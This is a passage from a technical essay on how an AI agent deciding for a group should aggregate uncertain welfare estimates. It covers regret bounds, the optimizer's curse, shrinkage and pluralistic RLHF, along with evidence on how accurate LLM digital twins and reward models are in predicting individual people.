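| *Ex post* total, as an equivalent | 0.788 (reject it) | 0.788 (reject it) |
| Expected equivalent | 0.788 (reject it) | 0.825 (choose it) |

Only the expected equivalent matches Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's judgments in both cases. Its drawback is that the decision about Adam can depend on people it doesn't affect. If Bill has a utility of 0.1 whatever happens, the expected equivalent is 0.1778 when Adam gets the first medicine and 0.1776 when he gets the second, so Teresa should now refuse the risk on Adam's behalf. Bill's utility wouldn't affect the choice under either prioritarian total, and many prioritarians count that as one of the main attractions of their view.

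In the running example, suppose the agent learns that Ana's utility under C is either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and is certain about everything else. Her expected utility is still 5, so an *ex ante* agent using logarithms still chooses C. For an *ex post* agent, C's total falls from 6.98 to 6.76, below B's 6.96, so the agent chooses B. The *ex post* agent would slightly prefer B even if the two possible utilities were 3.8 and 6.2.

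The methods also require different information. An *ex ante* agent needs only each person's expected utility under each option. An *ex post* agent also needs to know how uncertain those utilities are, and if it uses the expected equivalent, whether people's utilities are likely to be high or low together. Suppose the second medicine leaves both children at 1 or both at 0.65. The *ex post* total is the same as before, so an agent that uses it still rejects the medicine. But the expected equivalent rises to 0.825, because the children always end up equally well off. An agent that uses the expected equivalent must therefore judge whether its doubts about an option concern something that would affect everyone alike, such as what B involves, or each person separately.

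## How much is lost by acting on the estimates, and what reduces the loss?

Errors in the estimates cause a loss only when they lead the group to choose a worse option. The largest possible loss depends only on the errors for the best option and the chosen one.

### A limit on the loss

Let $W(x)$ be the true welfare of option $x$ under some aggregate, and $\hat W(x)$ the agent's estimate of it. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than $e$. If $x^*$ is the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate, we can split the regret into three parts:

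$$W(x^*) - W(\hat x) = \big[W(x^*) - \hat W(x^*)\big] + \big[\hat W(x^*) - \hat W(\hat x)\big] + \big[\hat W(\hat x) - W(\hat x)\big].$$

The first and last parts are each at most $e$. The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat x$ has the highest estimate, so the plug-in choice loses at most $2e$. The loss is nearly $2e$ when the agent underrates the best option by $e$ and overrates by $e$ an option that is almost $2e$ worse.

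The Lipschitz constant limits how much errors in individual utilities can contribute to $e$. If no utility is off by more than $d$, regret is at most $2d$ under the average, the minimum or a Kolm-Pollak rule. For an Atkinson rule with $\eta = 2$ and a hundred people, the bound rises to $200d$. In the running example, a maximin agent is sure to avoid A if all its errors are below 2. A utilitarian agent is sure to choose A only if its errors are all below 0.5, because A's average is 1 above the others'. These bounds don't apply to leximin, which has no score.

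When the agent decides repeatedly, the losses add up. Berdoz and Wattenhofer study an automated policymaker that discounts welfare by a factor $\gamma$ per period. If its estimate of the long-run welfare following each action is always within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by always taking the action with the highest estimate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is $20\varepsilon$.

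### The winner tends to be overrated

Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is not. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat W(\hat x)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat W(x^*)\big] = W(x^*) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[W(\hat x)\big].$$

On average, the agent expects more from its choice than it gets. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In the running example with noise of standard deviation 2, a utilitarian agent picks A about 63% of the time. The option it picks has an estimated average of 7.08 and a true average of 6.38.

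Overestimating the chosen option does no harm by itself, but the agent can choose a worse option when it knows some options better than others. Suppose one option's average is known to be 5.5, while ten others have true averages of 5 and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. About 97% of the time, at least one of the ten estimates exceeds 5.5, and the agent picks a worse option.

Under maximin, the curse counteracts the downward bias in estimated minima. On average, the agent underestimates B's minimum by about 1.5 and C's by about 1.4. But it picks the option with the highest estimated minimum, which favors higher estimates. The chosen option's estimated minimum therefore averages 4.43, only 0.29 below its average true minimum of 4.72. With enough options, the curse outweighs the bias. If the agent chooses among ten options identical to C, the chosen option's estimated minimum averages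 5.7, although every true minimum is 5.

### Preferences learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show raters two responses from a language model and ask which is better. They then fit a numerical "reward" to these judgments and train the model to score well on it. Language model developers rarely ask anyone to state a utility directly.

The usual method pools everyone's answers, which can hide a compromise between groups. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of a population values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each pooled comparison is a draw, so the data don't identify the middle response as a compromise. A utilitarian loses nothing, because all three responses have the same average, but a maximin agent that picks the first or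 last response leaves half the population with 0 instead of 0.5.

Zhong and colleagues therefore keep a record of which party gave each answer, where a party can be one person or a group. They assume that:

- a party prefers one response to another with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in reward (the Bradley-Terry-Luce model);
- each party's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response;
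- the weights of all $M$ parties can be built from a much smaller number $r$ of shared patterns, and the parties differ enough to reveal every pattern;
- the parties answer honestly, and the comparisons vary enough to distinguish different weights.

With $n$ comparisons per party, regret is then at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\ln d}{M} + \ln\frac{M}{\delta}\right)},$$

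with probability at least $1-\delta$. The coefficient $C^*$ is large when the data say little about responses like those the best policy would give. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. More parties help too, because they share the work of finding the patterns. In the researchers' simulations, $d$ and $M$ are 24 and $r$ is 3, so at 95% confidence the bracket is about 44. With 240 parties it would be about 20.

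The bound has the same form for the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of aggregate mainly determines which social goal the agent pursues, not how hard the rewards are to learn. This holds for the bound, but actual losses may still differ. The bound depends on how badly the agent might misjudge any one party, so it doesn't account for errors that cancel between parties when rewards are averaged. The geometric mean's bound matches the others only because the researchers add a constant to every reward to keep all the values well above zero.

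That constant cancels out of every comparison, so no amount of data can show what it should be, and Zhong and colleagues note that a different constant may make a different policy best. Adding a separate constant to each party's utilities doesn't affect which policy has the highest average, but it can change which one maximin chooses. If one party is worse off than another whatever the response, comparisons between responses will never show it. The bound on maximin's regret therefore holds only if the assumed utility levels are right.

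### One question per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study how little an agent needs to ask people. They represent each person as a direction in $d$-dimensional space and each option as a point within distance $B$ of the origin. A person's utility for an option is the inner product of the two, so it is highest for the options farthest along that person's direction.

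The agent can estimate the average person, and hence every option's average utility, by asking each person to make only one comparison. If it asks a number of people proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, it can estimate each average to within $\varepsilon B$, so by the argument above it loses at most $2\varepsilon B$.

An agent that asks each person for only one comparison learns nothing reliable about inequality. Suppose that half the people have preferences that point in one direction and the other half have preferences that point in the opposite direction. Every comparison then splits them evenly, whatever the two directions are. Every option has an average utility of zero, but some options leave everybody near zero while others are very good for one half and very bad for the other. To tell these options apart, the agent needs two answers from the same person, or one answer that includes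 whether the preference is strong.

With two comparisons each, the agent can maximize the average minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of people's utilities. This isn't one of our four rules, though it often agrees with them. In the running example, it picks A when $\alpha$ is below about 0.34 and C when it is above. The guaranteed loss is now at most

$$2\sqrt{3}\,(\alpha+1)\,B\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

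With $B = \alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.69, compared with 0.02 for the plain average, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many people for the average and sixteen times as many for a rule that penalizes spread.

The square root arises because the agent estimates the variance and then takes its square root. If an option's true variance is 0 and the agent estimates it as 0.0001, the estimated standard deviation is off by 0.01. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the same error in the variance changes the estimated standard deviation by only about 0.0001. The slow rate is therefore a worst case that applies to options people agree about.

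Ge and colleagues also approximate the average logarithm of utility from the averages of utility, its square, its cube and so on. If everyone's utility is between 1 and 9, the first five of these averages determine the result to within about 0.01. If utilities can range from 0.01 to 10, guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about sixty.

### How many people must the agent ask?

In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, a policymaker asks a random sample of people how they would rate a predicted state of society and treats their answers as exact, so the only error in its estimate comes from not asking everybody. Berdoz and Wattenhofer bound this error for each power mean. The next table applies their formula to a million people with utilities between 1 and 10, where the policymaker wants its estimate to be within 0.5 of the true welfare with 95% probability.

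| Aggregate | People to ask |
|---|---|
| Average | 600 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1$ | 4,300 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 2$ | 193,000 |
| Minimum | 950,000 |

The figures for the Atkinson rules are conservative, and a less general argument might show that far fewer people are needed. The last figure arises because, if only one person is at the bottom, a random sample of 95% of the population still misses that person 5% of the time. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore leave the minimum out of their theorems.

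Predicting the consequences accurately enough is harder still. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the policymaker wants long-run welfare to fall short of the best achievable by no more than a tenth of its possible range. Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition, if an event's true probability is 50%, the model's estimate may be wrong by at most about 0.025 percentage points. They accept that such a policymaker is unlikely to be the main tool for social decisions.

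### Averaging over the possible utilities

An agent that knows how uncertain it is can do better than treat its estimates as true. For any option $x$, the expected regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y W(y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[W(x)\big],$$

where the average is over everything the utilities might be, given what the agent knows. The first term is the same whatever the agent chooses. To minimize expected regret, it should therefore compute the aggregate for each possible set of utilities and choose the option with the highest average result, as Fleurbaey and Zuber's method does with the equally distributed equivalent.

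This again makes no difference to the sum, but it can make a large difference to maximin. Suppose the first option gives one person a utility of 2 and another 8, and the agent thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to be the one who gets 2. The second option gives both of them 4. Each has an expected utility of 5 under the first option, so an agent that applies maximin to expected utilities chooses it. But one of them is certain to end up with 2 under that option, so its expected minimum is 2, compared with 4 for the second option.

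The minimum of the expected utilities is never below the expected minimum, and the gap is widest when many people are near the bottom. Suppose one option gives four people expected utilities of 4.8, 9, 9 and 9, and another gives each of them 5, with independent normal uncertainty of standard deviation 1 about each utility. The second option looks better because its lowest expected utility is higher by 0.2. But its expected minimum is only 3.97, compared with 4.8 for the first option, because one of the four people is probably well below 5.

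The same arithmetic made the estimated minimum too low when everyone's true utility was 5 and the estimates scattered around it. Here the estimates are fixed and the true utilities scatter around them, so the lower figure is correct. Which description fits depends on how much people's true utilities vary. An agent that ignores that variation and centres its uncertainty on its raw estimates will count the noise twice.

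A leximin agent could compare options by their expected lowest utility, then by their expected second-lowest, and so on. But exact ties would again be so rare that the expected lowest utility would decide nearly every choice.

### Shrinking the estimates

To avoid counting noise twice, the agent can pull each estimate towards the average. If true utilities are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $s^2$, the best prediction of someone's utility is

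$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\hat u - m).$$

The noisier the estimate, the closer the prediction is to $m$. Suppose the true gains from a large set of policies average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One policy has an estimated gain of 3 with a standard error of 3, and another has 2 with a standard error of 0.5. The predictions are 0.3 and 1.6, so the second policy is the better choice. Using the predictions directly counters the optimizer's curse, because they apply the largest discount to the estimates that are most likely to be high by luck.

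Moon (2026), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, studies a planner who can slightly raise or cut spending on each of many policies and has a noisy estimate of each policy's benefits and costs. Welfare is a weighted sum with known weights. The planner would ideally use the predictions above, but doesn't know how the true effects are distributed, so Moon estimates that distribution from all the policies together, a method called empirical Bayes.

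If the number of policies grows but each estimate stays equally noisy, the plug-in choice can remain a fixed distance below the best achievable welfare, after adjusting for the number of policies. The planner keeps raising spending on some policies where it should cut spending. With shrinkage, the shortfall tends to zero at a rate of about one over the square root of the number of policies, provided the planner assumes the right family of distributions. Moon applied both methods to 127 real policies. Shrinkage had a positive estimated effect on welfare and the plug-in choice a negative one under several ways of limiting the planner's changes. Shrinkage assumes unbiased estimates with known standard errors, so it does not correct a bias that all the studies share.

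Moon's planner needs only one prediction per benefit and cost because its welfare is a sum. For rules that favour the worse off, the predictions alone mislead. In the last section they made the geometric mean slightly too high, and they distort the minimum much more. The table shows this for a thousand people whose true utilities average 5, when true utilities and noise both have a variance of 1:

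| Utilities used | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 5 | 1.8 |
| Raw estimates | 5 | 0.4 |
| Shrunken estimates | 5 | 2.7 |
| Average over the possible utilities | 5 | 1.8 |

Raw estimates make the worst-off person seem worse off than they are, and shrunken estimates make them seem better off. In the last row, the agent combines the two remedies by shrinking the estimates, drawing many possible sets of utilities around them to account for the remaining uncertainty, and averaging the minimum over the draws. This gives the right answer on average if the agent is right about how utilities and errors are distributed.

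Whether shrinkage changes the choice depends on the rule. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them towards a common average rescales and shifts them all in the same way. This doesn't change the choice under the sum or maximin, but it can change the choice under the sum of logarithms. In the running example, the twelve utilities average 6.08 and have a standard deviation of about 2. If the noise has the same standard deviation, the agent should move every estimate about halfway to the average. Suppose that the raw estimates happen to be exactly right. Shrinkage raises Ana's estimated utility from 1 to 3.5 under A and from 5 to 5.5 under C, and an agent that adds up logarithms now chooses A.

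Unequal noise can also lead maximin to the wrong choice. Suppose the agent knows everyone's utilities exactly except Ana's, and its estimates of hers are so noisy that it keeps only a fifth of her distance from the average. Her 1 under A becomes 5.07. If the choice is between A and B, the agent picks A, because Ben's 5 under B is now the lowest number in either option. Most people who look as badly off as Ana on such weak evidence would really be close to average. But the estimate will be wrong for the few who are not, and the agent is most likely to miss them in groups about which it has the least data.

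### Choosing by a lower bound

A more cautious agent computes a lower bound for each option's welfare and picks the option with the highest bound. If every bound $L(x)$ really is below the true welfare, then

$$W(\hat x) \geq L(\hat x) \geq L(x^*),$$

so the regret is at most $W(x^*) - L(x^*)$. Only the uncertainty about the best option matters. The agent may know next to nothing about the others, because a poorly known option has a low bound and can't win by luck. Zhong and colleagues choose policies this way, which is why their coefficient $C^*$ depends on how well the data cover the best policy and no other.

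In *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty*, Lobo, Payan and colleagues develop two versions of the idea for allocating scarce resources. Their main example is assigning reviewers to conference papers, where nobody knows how good a match is until the review arrives. In the first version, the agent specifies a set of utilities that very probably contains the true ones, and judges each allocation by its worst case within that set. In the second, the agent needs a full probability distribution, and judges each allocation by its average welfare over, say, the worst 5% of possibilities, a measure called conditional value at risk.

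A lower bound on average utility can be much higher than the worst average in a set built to contain everyone's utilities. Suppose a thousand people each have an estimated utility of 5, with independent noise of standard deviation 2, on a scale that starts at 0. A 95% lower bound on the average is about 4.9, and so is the average over the worst 5% of possibilities. Now suppose the agent wants a set that contains all thousand utilities at once with 95% probability. If it limits the total squared error, the set is an ellipsoid, and the worst average in it is about 2.9. If it gives each person a separate interval, each interval has to extend almost 8 points below the estimate, which is past the bottom of the scale, so the worst average is 0.

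This kind of caution is useless for maximin over individuals in a large population, because somebody's utility could always be close to 0, so every option gets much the same score. Lobo and colleagues therefore leave out individual maximin and apply the rule to groups, such as the subject areas of papers. With ten groups of a hundred people, the agent can be 95% sure that all ten averages are above 4.5, though again these averages don't show who is badly off within each group.

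Caution treats poorly measured people in the opposite way to shrinkage. Consider two options for two people, where Ana's estimates could be off by 4 and Ben's by only 0.5:

| | Ana | Ben | Lowest estimate | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 6 ± 4 | 5 ± 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Second option | 7 ± 4 | 4 ± 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

A plug-in maximin agent picks the first option because it helps Ben. Shrinking Ana's estimates towards an average of 6 wouldn't change that choice. The cautious agent picks the second option because the least-known person could be the worst off, and it treats her as if she were. That may be a good policy if the agent knows least about people who tend to be badly off. Otherwise it favours people because their welfare is hard to measure, at the expense of someone the agent knows is badly off.

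Caution can also prevent any action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose letting an opaque AI system govern, but blocking any action unless its estimated long-run welfare exceeds a threshold by a margin for error. The margin widens as the model of society becomes less accurate, so with a poor enough model the system may do nothing.

An agent that applies maximin over states before it sees any data can end up ignoring the data. Suppose the status quo is known to give a welfare of 5, and a new policy could give anything from 0 to 10. The agent will get a noisy estimate of the new policy's welfare and must decide in advance how to respond to it. If the policy's true welfare is 0, any plan that sometimes adopts it does worse than 5 on average, because noise will sometimes make even that policy look good. Only a plan that never adopts the policy guarantees 5. More data do not change this unless they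 eliminate the noise. The cautious agents above avoid this problem because they first use the data to rule out implausible states and then guard only against those that remain.

### Measuring where it matters

All three remedies make better use of the estimates the agent has. If it can also collect more, it should do so where errors affect the aggregate most. Let $w_i$ be the change in the equally distributed equivalent per unit of error in person $i$'s utility. With $m_i$ independent measurements of that person, each with standard deviation $s_i$, the variance of the estimated equivalent is roughly

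$$\sum_i \frac{w_i^2 s_i^2}{m_i}.$$

One more measurement of person $i$ reduces this by about $w_i^2 s_i^2/m_i^2$. The agent should go on until that reduction is the same for everybody, which means making $m_i$ proportional to $w_i s_i$. Under the sum, everyone has the same $w_i$, so the agent should simply measure people in proportion to how noisy their estimates are. Under an Atkinson rule, $w_i$ is proportional to $u_i^{-\eta}$, and under a Kolm-Pollak rule to $e^{-\alpha u_i}$. For two people with utilities of 1 and 10 and equal noise, the first person's share of the measurements is:

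| Aggregate | Share for the person at 1 |
|---|---|
| Sum | 50% |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 0.5$ | 76% |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1$ | 91% |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 2$ | 99% |
| Kolm-Pollak, $\alpha = 1$ | 99.99% |
| Maximin | nearly all |

The figure for maximin matches Cousins's advice for two groups with these utilities. In option A, an agent using logarithms should spend 74% of its measurement effort on Ana. If it divided that effort equally among the four people, it would need 2.3 times as many measurements to reach the same precision.

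The agent must know roughly who is badly off before it can decide whom to measure, so it can use a first round of interviews to find the people who seem worst off and a second to measure them more accurately. In the earlier large-population example, one option leaves one person at 1 and 999 at 9, and the other leaves everyone at 5. With noise of standard deviation 2 and two interviews per person under each option, a maximin agent picks the wrong option about 65% of the time. If it instead interviews everyone once and spends the other thousand interviews under each option on the fifty people with the lowest first answers, twenty each, the person at 1 is among those fifty about 99% of the time. If the agent then judges each option by the lowest average from the second round, it picks the wrong one only about 1% of the time, with the same number of interviews.

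It should leave the first answers out of those averages. The fifty people are in the second round partly because their first answers were unluckily low, so including those answers would bring back some of the downward bias. The errors in the twenty interviews must also be independent. If someone habitually gives cheerful answers, all twenty will be too high, and a high first answer may already have kept that person off the list.

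## How accurate are AI models of other people, and whom do they misjudge most?

Interviewing fifty people twenty times each is expensive, so researchers and companies increasingly ask a large language model (LLM) to predict the answers. A digital twin is a model that receives a long record of one real person's earlier answers and has to respond as that person would. An agent that estimates Ana's utility from information about her does much the same thing.

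The studies below test AI predictions of survey answers, of choices between two texts, and of life satisfaction. None of them measures utility in our sense, which is how well off each of several options would leave the same person. They can show how much better a model predicts an individual than general knowledge about people would allow, and whether its errors have a pattern, but not how large the errors in a particular table of utilities would be.

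### How much do personal data help?

In an early study, Olivier Toubia and colleagues put about 500 questions to each of 2,058 Americans and used the answers to build an AI model, or "digital twin", of each person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), these twins predicted further answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and the twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own earlier answers at predicting their later ones. But neither percentage shows how much the 500 answers helped, because a model can guess many answers correctly without knowing anything about the person.

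In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited people from the same sample to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with their digital twins' answers. They also ran the model without personal data. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) makes the same comparison using a long-running German household panel, and *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dutch one. The table compares results for the same model with and without personal data.

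| Study | Test | Score | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 Americans, 164 outcomes | Closeness | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | 500 Germans, 183 questions | Closeness | 0.65–0.66 | 0.762 |
| Jia and colleagues | 500 Dutch people, core survey questions | Exact matches | 0.478 | 0.531 |

Closeness is 1 minus the distance between the predicted and actual answers, as a share of the scale's range. A prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. (The German study also includes questions without a scale, where only an exact match scores.) Random answers in the American study score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, it means an average error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 when the model has no personal data.

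A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and party, scored 0.746, almost as high as the American twins. The full record did help to tell people apart, though. Across participants, the correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 with demographics only and 0.08 with no personal data.

The German results are much better, with a correlation of up to 0.59, and one likely reason is the choice of test questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann set aside a random fifth of the questions in an existing survey. Many of these concern housing, jobs or migration, and a model can infer the answers from a person's other answers about the same subject. Only about 4% concern attitudes, values or personality. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on studies about new subjects. That is closer to the task of an agent that must predict how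 people would fare under an option they have never tried.

Using the same data better can also help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced each person's full record from Toubia's survey with a learned summary of the evidence relevant to the question. This raised a small 2026 model's exact matches from 57% to 62%. Using a newer model seems to help less. In Peng and colleagues' tests, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better overall than the older GPT-4.1. Jia and colleagues found only small differences between three newer models, though stronger ones have appeared since.

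Researchers test reward models by having them predict which of two responses a particular user would prefer. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models pick the right response 70–75% of the time without seeing the user's profile, because many people want similar things from an answer. A model that receives the user's criteria is right about 98–99% of the time, so most of the errors made without the profile concern personal tastes. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that a reward model trained for personalisation reached accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets, where a general one reached 67.8% and 69.2%.

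An overall accuracy of 75% can hide very bad results for a minority. It could mean 80% for nine tenths of users and 30%, which is worse than a coin toss, for the tenth whose tastes run opposite to the majority's. Even a perfect score would only show that the model correctly predicts which option each person prefers, and an agent can't apply the sum or maximin to preferences alone.

### Predicting life satisfaction

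*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of estimated utility. The study asked four language models to predict how satisfied each of 1,000 people in each of 64 countries was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10, given the person's income, health, marital status, country and other traits.

The two best models missed by 1.57 points on average and the worst by 1.80. An ordinary regression, fitted to 80% of the data and tested on the rest, missed by 1.37. The models were fairly small, dated from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody had trained them for this task, so these results are not the best AI can do. But the regression shows that the descriptions contained information the models did not use.

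Many of our earlier examples assumed normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, which produces an average miss of 1.6 points. That is about the size of the better models' errors here. But we also assumed that errors are independent and average to zero for everybody, whereas these models made their largest errors about people with a satisfaction of 4 or less and erred in the same direction about whole countries.

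Life satisfaction is only a proxy for utility. The study measures how well a model can guess a person's current life satisfaction from a description, but an agent choosing between A, B and C has to predict how each option would change it. People's reports also contain offsets and stretches from how they use the scale, so some of the error attributed to a model may come from the respondent.

### Predictions that make people too similar

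In the American mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's real answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues describe this as shrinkage towards the base model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no personal data.

Averages can be fairly accurate even when individual predictions are too similar. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered predictions for 22 questions before the real survey. Half of the predicted averages were within 0.06 of the true averages on a 0-to-1 scale, but the simulated people agreed with one another more than real people did. Training the model on an earlier round of the survey helped it predict which questions would divide people most, but it still underestimated how much they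 would differ. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found much the same with data on health and nutrition. With some human data for calibration, models can give unbiased estimates for a population, but they don't distinguish between individuals with the same demographic profile.

To see what this does to a choice, suppose a model knows exactly how good each option is on average but only partly knows how people differ. Let $m(x)$ be the average utility under option $x$, and $\lambda$ the share of each person's distance from that average which the predictions keep:

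$$\hat u_i(x) = m(x) + \lambda\,\big(u_i(x) - m(x)\big).$$

The average is right for any $\lambda$, so a utilitarian agent still chooses correctly. The other rules wrongly switch to A when $\lambda$ is low enough:

| Rule | Switches to A when $\lambda$ is below |
|---|---|
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1$ | 0.85 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 2$ | 0.63 |
| Kolm-Pollak, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.39 |
| Maximin, leximin | 0.20 |

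At $\lambda = 0.5$, Ana's predicted utility under A is 3.9, but her true utility is 1. This error seriously understates how badly off she is and leads an agent using logarithms to choose A. A maximin agent still rejects A because the lowest predicted utility under B or C is 5.4.

Maximin's choice is the last to change here as $\lambda$ falls, because Ana is so far below everyone else. In a larger group it changes sooner. In the earlier choice, where one option leaves everybody at 5 and the other leaves one person at 1 and 999 at 9, maximin picks the unequal option whenever $\lambda$ is below about a half.

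We can estimate $\lambda$ from the published correlations. If we plot predicted against actual answers and fit a straight line, its slope is

$$\lambda = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}}{\sigma_{\text{actual}}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations. In the mega-study, $r$ averages 0.20 and the predictions nearly always vary less than the real answers, so $\lambda$ is typically below 0.2. Someone two standard deviations below the average would then look less than 0.4 below it. For the best German twins, $\lambda$ is at most 0.59 unless their answers vary more than those of real people.

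An agent could stretch the predictions until they vary as much as real answers. The lowest prediction might then be about as low as the true minimum, but it would usually be for someone other than the worst-off person. In the screening model from earlier, the fifth of people with the lowest predictions includes 28% of the true worst-off fifth when the correlation is 0.2, compared with 20% for a random choice. With a correlation of 0.59, it includes 49%.

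A low average error can also hide large errors for some people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Half of the group scored 4.25 or more, so predicting a high score for everyone would usually be nearly right. A model of welfare could achieve a low average error in the same way in a population where most people are doing well.

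The regressions in the life satisfaction study showed some of this flattening too. They also made their largest errors about people at the extremes, though the pattern was stronger for the language models. Averaging over the possible utilities, the remedy from the last section, requires the agent to know how uncertain each prediction is, which it can't learn from a single predicted number.

Twins also tend to make people seem more typical of their demographic group than they are. In the mega-study, the full twins' answers were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone (an average distance of 0.132) than to those of real people. An agent that uses such twins to try to apply maximin to individuals will in effect apply it mainly to demographic groups. For example, the model may miss that Ana is miserable if she is well educated and has a high income.

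More personal data can be valuable even when they don't make the predictions more accurate. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics predict 3 for both, and full twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by 1, but only the full twins get the order right. If the numbers were utilities, a maximin agent using the full twins would know whom to help. The shared error of 1 wouldn't matter, as long as it was the same under every option.

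### Pooling people who disagree

A single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons predicts the same utilities for everyone, so it captures none of the differences between people. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The model rates all three as equally good, which hides the conflict over the first and third responses that makes the second a compromise.

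The problem doesn't depend on an even split. If 60% of people share the first half's preferences, the first response wins most pooled comparisons and gets the highest reward. It is the right choice for a utilitarian, since the average utilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Under maximin, the middle response is still best, but this can't be inferred from the pooled data.

Pooling can mislead a utilitarian too. If both halves of the even split value the middle response at 0.7, it has the highest average, since the other two responses still average 0.5. But if people always pick the response they prefer, every pooled comparison is still a draw, because a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. If people choose less consistently when their preference is weaker, as in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the middle response wins about 55% of its comparisons, and with enough data the agent can identify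 it as the best.

Zhong and colleagues point out that pooling is also an ethical decision, because the method of fitting the reward determines how conflicting preferences are combined. Recording who gave each answer lets the agent choose openly which rule to use for combining them. But the record has to group people along the lines on which they disagree. If it groups them by age when the disagreement is between city and rural people, each age group may contain both camps, and the compromise is lost again.

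### Errors that point the same way

Twins that all run on the same model can share its biases. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average is therefore about as accurate as the average of ten real people. Adding more twins would hardly help, just as averaging a thousand estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is only about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones.

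Many of these differences had a recognizable direction. The twins were more likely than the real participants to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare. They also expressed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They tended to do better than the people they represented on questions with correct answers.

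Such biases matter most when the options differ in the thing the model is biased about. Suppose one option involves hiring by algorithm and the others don't. An agent that relies on twins may overestimate everyone's utility under that option alone. In our example, a utilitarian agent wrongly picks C if it overestimates everyone's utility under C by more than 1. A maximin agent wrongly picks A only if it overestimates everyone's utility under A by more than 4. The threshold for wrongly picking A is 3.3 for the Kolm-Pollak rule with $\alpha = 1$, but only 0.44 for the sum of logarithms.

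For comparison, if people's utilities have a standard deviation of 2, an error of 0.35 standard deviations is 0.7 points. If that error raises only the estimate for A, only the agent using logarithms makes the wrong choice. But if the agent overestimates C and underestimates A by 0.7 points each, the utilitarian choice is also wrong. These examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much such biases differ between options in a real decision.

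Averaging several models' predictions removes only the errors they don't share. In the life satisfaction study, all four models gave too little weight to how free people feel and underestimated the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor. All except Claude also greatly overestimated how much education matters after accounting for income and other traits. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how often people write about education as a route to success.

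### Whose welfare do models misjudge most?

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across gender, age and type of household in the Netherlands. The two results are compatible, because income and education were not among Jia and colleagues' main comparisons. Jia and colleagues also found that the models were much less accurate for people with unusual combinations of answers, and on questions where people's answers vary a lot.

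When misery is rare, this is a problem for rules that favour the worse off. A person can belong to a demographic group that the model predicts well and still be among the people it misjudges most, so checking accuracy group by group may not reveal these errors.

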